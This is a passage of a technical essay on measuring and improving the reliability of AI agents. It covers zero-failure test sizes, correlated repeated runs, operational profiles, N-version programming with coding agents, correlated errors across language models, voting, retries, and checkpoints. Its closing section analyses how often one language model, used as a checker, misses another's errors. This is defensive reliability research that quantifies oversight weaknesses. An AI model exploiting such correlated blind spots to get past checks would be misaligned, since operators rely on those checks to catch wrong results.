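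| Failures allowed | Runs for 99% | Runs for 99.9% | Chance that an agent failing once in 1,000 runs passes the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. Suppose a team plans 299 runs, sees a failure, extends the test to 473 runs, sees another and extends it to 628. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass this procedure about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the agent after each failed test and starting again carries a similar risk. If the repairs do nothing, the same agent has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five separate 299-run tests.

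### Why repeats of one task count for less

The formula requires 299 independent runs. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because whatever makes the task easy or hard affects all of them. If an agent enters the same invoice correctly 299 times, the developer has learned a lot about how it handles that invoice but very little about how it will handle others.

This effect is strong in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs by the same AI system on the same task and found that 83% of the groups were unanimous, with every run passing or every run failing. If the runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60% would have been unanimous. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given system. Their own model gives less weight to tasks with many runs, since the repeats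 are partly redundant.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites another measure that Merlet Echavarría derived from the same data. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent and followed METR's average curve, it would be nearly seven times shorter.

An analyst can measure the correlation between runs of the same task as

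$$\rho = \frac{p_2 - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed and $p_2$ is the chance that two runs of one task both succeed. If 80% of runs succeed and both runs of a pair succeed 72% of the time, $\rho$ is (0.72 − 0.64)/0.16, or 0.5. A test with $k$ tasks run $m$ times each is then worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 30 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the developer pays for 300 runs and gets the value of 300/5.5, or about 55. If all 300 succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%, not the 1% that 300 independent runs would support. More repeats hardly help, because even an unlimited number of runs of these 30 tasks would be worth only 60.

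The formula describes how precisely a test measures an average, so it is rough when there are no failures. The limit is 3.4% under the beta-binomial distribution, which Nguyen and Fithian use to model repeated runs, and 9.5% if every task either always passes or always fails. A test with no failures can't show which figure is right, because each task's runs all have the same result. The developer has to estimate the correlation from an earlier version that failed more often.

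Repeats can still save money when tasks are expensive to prepare. The cheapest number of runs per task is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose a task costs $90 to write and check, each run costs $10 and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. Three runs per task is then the cheapest choice. To get as much information as 299 independent runs would give, the developer could run 200 tasks three times each for $24,000, 299 tasks once each for $29,900 or 165 tasks ten times each for $31,350.

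Different tasks can also resemble each other. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian use the family as the unit when they calculate intervals. A developer who generates 299 test invoices from five templates has far fewer than 299 independent tasks.

### Matching the test to the work

Independent test tasks support a promise to customers only if they represent what customers will ask for. In 1993 John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out a procedure for building an operational profile. The developer lists the types of customer, then the types of user within each, the modes the system runs in, the functions people use in each mode and the specific operations, with the share of use at every level. For the refund agent, the customers might be clothing and electronics shops, and the users might be shoppers and staff. The modes might be ordinary weeks and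 the January sales, and one operation might be refunding a disputed card payment. If the developer draws test tasks at random in these proportions, the zero-failure formula applies to the failure rate in service.

Success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) vary unusually widely by type of work. Without human help, OpenAI's coding agents completed an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs between 1 August and 18 October 2026, but only 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At these rates, a team that divides its assignments equally between the two would see 52% succeed, a team with 90% monitoring would see 74%, and one with 90% serving code would see 30%. Testing a million assignments from one mix would measure its success rate precisely,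 but the result wouldn't apply to a team with a different mix.

The conclusion from a test with no failures depends just as much on the mix of tasks. Suppose 299 failure-free runs consisted of 269 routine refunds and 30 disputed ones, matching a shop where 10% of refunds are disputed. The test supports 99% reliability at that shop. But 30 failure-free runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on disputed refunds, so at a shop where half the refunds are disputed, the same test supports only about 95%. Reweighting the runs, as in importance sampling, corrects the estimate for the new mix but doesn't make up for having so few runs on disputed refunds.

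A reported success rate also depends on how the company records success. OpenAI's rates count only work completed without intervention. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose 46 assignments succeed, 54 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 55%.

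### An estimate that includes usage and prior doubt

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present HIP-LLM, a method that combines an operational profile with an assessor's beliefs before the test. They define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. Two earlier statistical methods for evaluating language models estimated only the failure probability and did not model the profile explicitly.

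HIP-LLM divides the work into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It treats domains as independent but lets results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain. An assessor with 300 Python runs and only 20 in C++ can therefore use the Python results to refine the C++ estimate. The method then weights the subdomains and domains by their share of use.

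People can reasonably disagree about the prior, the probability distribution that represents the assessor's beliefs before the test, so HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports the range of results. In a simplified example with one kind of work, an agent completes 299 test runs without a failure, and a buyer wants to know the chance of another 100 clean runs. A cautious prior, equivalent to 2 failures in 20 earlier runs, gives 58%. A favourable one, equivalent to 1 failure in 200, gives 83%. A range this wide means the answer still depends mostly on the assessor's prior beliefs. After 2,990 clean runs, the range narrows to between 94% and 97%.

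Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on several benchmark datasets and report that it describes reliability in more detail than existing approaches. But they also argue that benchmarks do not represent how people use a model, which limits what those experiments can establish. A convincing check would compare the method's forecasts with the failures that occur once the model is in use.

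They also restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and warn that agents whose outcomes depend on one another through memory or tools need a fundamentally different model. That may be too strict if the assessor counts a whole run as one trial. The steps within a run depend on each other, but two runs can be independent if the scaffold clears the history and resets the tools in between. Runs are not independent if the agent keeps notes from one to the next, or if a refund agent's wrong entry in the shop's ledger misleads the next run.

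### Benchmark horizons and company records

Naam's comparison seems to test how far benchmark results carry over to a company's own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, without matching the models. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

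The OpenAI figure is consistent with the company's other results. In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without help. A log-logistic curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This curve is flatter than METR's usual one, so the ratio between the benchmark-based and internal horizons depends on the success rate chosen. Naam's headline ratio of 33 uses 80% success, and at 50% it would be roughly 15.

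Naam considers the objection that a few impossible assignments could flatten a curve in this way. If 15% of assignments are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a log-logistic curve with an exponent of 1, that alone makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long. A forecast of how much work will get done should include the impossible assignments because they are still part of the company's work, but a measure of how long a task the agent can handle should exclude them.

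METR's tasks also come with clear instructions that leave little to ask about, whereas an OpenAI agent that needed one clarification presumably counts as not having worked alone. METR mostly times engineers recruited for the purpose, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, and someone who knows a codebase needs less time than a newcomer. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the company cautions that their choices may have changed.

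Time horizons measured on benchmarks are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model succeeded at most of the test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons for mathematical puzzles, treats them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its tasks and human completion times, not as fixed properties of a model.

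The company records and the benchmark measure different things. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of assignment these companies can hand over and expect back finished, but the comparison doesn't show that METR's charts are wrong about the tasks they cover. The first item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for interpreting horizons is whether a benchmark's tasks represent real ones, and they assume that the answer is yes. An operator can't assume that and should sample tasks from the work the agent will do.

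### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Civil aviation requires any failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no one could measure such a low rate for software. By the rule of three, the test would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. They also argued that neither reliability growth models nor combining several versions of a program would avoid the problem. The models would have to extrapolate too far, and combining versions helps only if they fail independently, which would take an equally impractical test to show.

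Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, so that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the chance of $m$ more successes after $n$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is only about 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 will be is 9%. A record of success therefore supports a forecast over a similar number of future runs, but not over a thousand times as many.

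The standard example is the self-driving car. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation studied how much testing would show that self-driving cars were as safe as human drivers. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

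Agents are easier to test than cars in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a bank wants evidence that its agent sends money to the wrong account less than once in a million runs. It needs three million runs without this error, which would cost $300,000 at 10 cents each. The harder part is getting three million varied and realistic tasks with known correct outcomes. If one in 1,000 of the outcomes recorded as correct is wrong, staff will have 3,000 apparent failures to investigate, with any real failures mixed in among them.

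### Evidence from outside the test

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, without having to specify a full distribution. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, is at least

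$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence. The least favourable distribution puts the good agents at exactly $\varepsilon$ and all the others just above $p$, where they are hardest to detect. The 2020 study of Waymo's records also applied this approach to road testing.

Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% sure that an agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and already has some confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000.

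| Prior confidence in at most 1 failure in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the usual 2,995-run test by almost three-quarters, while 50% prior confidence makes it slightly longer. The method can't replace testing for extreme targets. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million, and wants to show that it is below one in a million, would be 90.1% confident after 10,000 runs without a failure. Almost all of that confidence would come from the prior, which was Littlewood and Strigini's objection.

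For conventional software, the prior comes largely from the design. Engineers can inspect the code, prove some of its properties and point to the record of similar products. They can do the same for the program around a language model, but not for the model's parameters. If the payment tool blocks transfers above $100 and transfers to accounts the customer hasn't registered, the bank can test or prove that rule separately. The agent may still choose the wrong registered account, but preventing the most expensive mistakes now depends on a few lines of ordinary code.

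An operator can also monitor the agent in service and limit what it may do until it has a record, without promising anything about very rare failures. After 299 clean runs, the shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $50, and after 2,995 runs up to $500. In both cases, the upper limit on expected losses is 50 cents per run. This works only where the operator can bear a failure and will notice it, so it is unsuitable for a mistake that must never happen. If staff detect only half of all wrong refunds, 299 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

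### What survives a change of model

This evidence applies only to the configuration tested, and operators replace the model far more often than airlines replace flight software. Some analysts carry old results forward with less weight, for example by counting ten old runs as one new run. Under that rule, 2,995 clean runs on the old model would count as about 300 on its successor, but the old results give no basis for choosing ten.

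Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2020 that using beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one can produce overconfidence, even when the new one is certain to be better. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 10%, and switching to the new model would cut a 10% rate to 1%. After 300 clean runs with the new model, an assessor who kept the old beliefs would rule out the 10% rate and conclude that the agent never fails. An assessor who correctly started with equal odds of zero and 1% would still see about a 5% chance that the rate is 1%, because a lower failure rate is harder to detect.

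To support a promise to customers, the operator should therefore start a new count, as with a growth model. The operator can still use the operational profile, the definitions of failure, the programs that check results, the estimated correlation between runs, and tests of fixed rules such as the payment limit. Old test tasks need more care because developers may have tuned the agent to them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that new models train on data similar to benchmarks, which inflates scores. A fresh sample from recent work avoids both problems. Past failures can serve as a separate check that old faults haven't returned.

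The time between model changes also limits the reliability an operator can demonstrate. A service that handles 10,000 runs a month and changes its model every six months completes 60,000 runs on each model. Even if none of them fails, the operator can claim at most 99.995% reliability, and only at the end of the six months.

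## Combining agents and retries when failures are shared

Testing supports only modest claims about a single agent, so companies may hope to achieve higher reliability by combining several. If two agents each succeed 99% of the time, at least one will succeed 99.99% of the time, but only if they fail independently.

### Rules for systems of parts

A system is in series if it needs every part to work. By Lusser's rule, an agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time then completes the whole job only 37% of the time. A system is in parallel if it needs only one part to work, and then the probabilities of failure multiply:

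$$R_{\text{series}} = R_1R_2\cdots R_n, \qquad R_{\text{parallel}} = 1-(1-R_1)(1-R_2)\cdots(1-R_n)$$

Both formulas assume that parts fail independently. Shared failures make a series system more reliable than its formula implies, and a parallel system less reliable. Suppose two parts each fail 1% of the time, always together. In series they work 99% of the time, slightly better than the 98% the formula gives. In parallel they also work 99% of the time, far short of the formula's 99.99%.

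Two pumps in parallel keep water flowing if either one runs, but when two parallel agents give different answers, someone has to determine which is right. If a program can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a test suite, one correct agent is enough. Otherwise the operator needs at least three agents and a majority vote. If each agent fails independently with probability $q$, two or more of the three fail with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, which is about 3 in 10,000 when $q$ is 1% and 2.8% when $q$ is 10%.

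The beta-factor model, which engineers developed for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, shows how much dependence costs. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each unit's failures has a cause that strikes all the units at once, while the rest are independent. All $n$ units then fail together with a probability of roughly

$$P_{\text{all}} \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^n$$

Two independent units that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a shared cause ($\beta$ = 10%), the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about one in 925. Adding a third unit would make total failure a hundred times rarer if the units were independent, but here it only reduces the probability to about one in 999. Halving $\beta$ to 5% would help more than adding any number of units, since two units would then fail together about once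 in 1,700 occasions.

Agents can share many causes of failure. Three copies of a purchasing agent may use the same model, read the same outdated price list and misunderstand the same sentence in their instructions. A supplier's faulty update reaches all of them at once.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming applies the parallel rule to software. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote among the versions decides each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the main test of one million cases.

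Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 test cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

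Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why people who never speak to each other can still fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

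The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult.

Suppose independently written programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead each input in a hard 2% causes half of all programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures, two programs fail together on one input in 200. A majority vote among three programs then fails on 1% of inputs, the same rate as a single program. If more than half of the programs fail on each hard input, voting does worse than a single program.

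### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents with 23 underlying models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. In the main test of a million cases, 27 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

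That comparison understates the dependence, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs, 5 shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but the researchers found 419. Most of the failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Using a different agent gave little protection, since 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents failed on exactly the same cases.

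Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Most of that gain probably came from outvoting the one poor program, which caused 56% of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting did little against the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all averaged 416 failures, close to the number of cases on which the mistake matters. Voting among three agents in this way protects an operator well against one bad agent, but much less against a specification that most agents misread.

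### Errors that different models share

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

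In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs of one test task, nine such votes are worth only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

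Part of that shortfall may come from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so nine models that all pick the less popular reading of an ambiguous sentence haven't necessarily made a mistake. But a test that asked the judges which of two responses was better gave almost the same result, with nine votes equivalent to two independent ones.

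A vote can succeed only if at least one member is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems. As in the beta-factor model, a small set of problems that every member fails hardly affects the correlations between pairs, but it accounts for most of the cases where a large group fails together. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 could also be problems with a wrong answer key, which would look the same in the results.

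Multiple-choice tests can hide this limit because, with four options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in multiple-choice and written form. At least one model was right on nearly every multiple-choice question, but all of them failed on the same 10 questions in written form. The written form is the better guide for agents, since most of their work has no list of options.

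Mixing models can still help a little if they are about equally good. A vote among three answers from different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, regardless of their accuracy. On a hard test, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

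### Voting on very small steps

Voting works far better when the errors are mostly random slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it.

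The system gave every move to a fresh call of the model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled answers to the same step until one led all others by $k$ votes.

The error rate of such a vote follows from a short argument. Suppose each sample is independently right with probability $p$ and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If the right answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, there were $j+k$ right votes, so that sequence of votes has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Exchanging right and wrong votes turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{j+k}p^j$. The first probability is always $[p/(1-p)]^k$ times the second, whatever $j$ is. Since one answer must eventually win,

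$$P(\text{wrong answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

For a model that is right 99% of the time, $p/(1-p)$ is 99, so each extra vote in the winning answer's lead divides the error rate by about 99.

| Lead required | Average votes per step | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
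| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 costs a third more and makes success nearly certain where failure had been likely. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only 3 because their model, the small and cheap GPT-4.1 mini, erred on the order of once in a thousand steps. With that lead, it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Keeping each step small matters as much as voting. If each call had to produce several moves, more of the samples would contain an error, and the system would need more samples before enough of them agreed. By the researchers' cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 100 moves costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

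The method also requires errors to differ from one sample to the next. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never went wrong on the same step. In the full puzzle, though, some steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted and drew a new one, since such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

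One very hard step would defeat the vote. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by 3 selects the wrong answer 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of 4 raises that to 84%, so more voting makes failure more likely. Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs have the same effect.

Few jobs divide as neatly as this puzzle. The model was given a correct strategy in advance, each step needed only a few facts, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The researchers chose the puzzle to test execution rather than planning, and a short conventional program can solve it without a language model. Copying one line of an invoice into an accounting system comes close to these conditions, but deciding whether a customer's complaint is justified does not, because every sample may misread the complaint in the same way.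 For steps with consequences, the agents should vote on a proposed action before any of them carries it out. Otherwise, each agent may issue the same refund separately.

### Retries as repair

Retrying a failed run restores service, as restarting a router does, and quick recovery can make up for frequent failures. An agent service that works for 50 hours between failures is available 90.9% of the time if recovery takes five hours, 99.0% if it takes half an hour and 99.9% if it takes three minutes.

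Recovery can't begin until the failure is detected, so repair time in the availability formula has to include detection time.

Suppose the service sometimes loses its connection to the payment system but keeps telling customers that their refunds are on the way. An automatic monitor detects 80% of these failures immediately and restarts the service in three minutes. Staff find the other 20% at a weekly review, on average 84 hours after they began. The average outage is then nearly 17 hours, and availability is 75%, compared with 99.9% if the monitor caught every failure. A faster restart would make no noticeable difference.

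Suppose an agent gets 10% of refund requests wrong. A checker examines each result, misses 20% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. The agent retries rejected requests, and staff take over when it runs out of attempts. The table shows how missed failures affect single requests in two situations with the same 10% failure rate. In the first, every attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing. In the second, half of the failures are shared, because the agent always fails on 5% of requests and has an independent 5.3% chance of failing on each attempt at the others.

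| Attempts allowed | Independent: wrong results accepted | Independent: left to staff | Half shared: wrong results accepted | Half shared: left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| No limit | 2.2% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |

When failures are independent, one retry handles nearly all the work that would otherwise go to staff and adds few wrong results. But retries can't bring wrong results below 2%, because the checker has already accepted that many on the first attempt.

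When failures are shared, retries do harm because every new attempt at an impossible request gives the checker another chance to miss the error. After three attempts, it has accepted a wrong result for 49% of these requests, and with unlimited attempts it eventually accepts one for all of them. If a staff member's time costs $20 per request, a second attempt pays for itself only if a wrong refund costs less than about $110, and a third only if it costs less than about $25. Retries would not increase the risk of accepting an error if the checker always judged the same error the same way, since it would either accept the first attempt or reject them all.

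Retries also have to account for any effects of the failed attempt. If the agent sent the money but crashed before recording the payment, a second attempt may pay the customer again. The payment tool can prevent this by numbering each payment request and refusing to pay the same request twice.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint saves work that has passed a check, so a later failure loses only the work done since then. Take the 100-step job at 99% per step, with a checker that again misses 20% of failures, and suppose repeated attempts are independent. If the checker checks only the finished job and the agent starts over after each rejection, 74% of accepted jobs are correct, and each takes 203 steps on average. If the checker checks the work after every ten steps and the agent repeats only the rejected ten steps, 81% are correct, and each takes 108 steps on average.

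With a perfect checker, every accepted job would be correct, and the two plans would average 273 and 111 steps. The imperfect checker seems faster only because it accepts some bad work.

Frequent checks are especially useful because an agent's errors often give no obvious sign. In Mittal's tests, 21% of runs contained a reply that the scaffold couldn't read as a valid action. A program catches every error of this sort, but it can't detect a wrong balance in the correct format unless it can calculate the balance itself.

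### What a second model misses

Where no program can check the result, companies often use another language model. A miss rate of 20% may be optimistic for such a checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it is

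$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When two models have the same error rate $p$ and one checks the other, the checker misses a share $p+\rho(1-p)$ of the other's errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, the checker misses 10% of the first model's errors. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between the written verdicts of 15 open models, it misses about a third. The correlation would have to be 0.11 for it to miss only 20%. The models in their experiment judged the same fixed claims, and the correlation may be higher when one model judges another's work.

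Choosing a checker from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found an error correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the same activity another way. It is usually better to choose a checker for its accuracy than for being from a different family.

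The benefit of retrying or passing work on depends on how well the checker identifies doubtful answers. Chen had a cheap model answer questions and used disagreement among five of its answers to decide which questions to send to an expensive model. This scored 12 percentage points higher than sending the same share of questions at random. When Chen added noise to the disagreement signal until it was little better than chance, the advantage fell to about one point.

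An operator can measure a checker's miss rate by planting known errors in finished work. If the checker misses 20 of 100 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%. Past failures make better test material than invented ones, which tend to be obvious and so make the checker look better than it is. The test set should include failures that users or auditors found, because failures the checker caught can't show what it misses.
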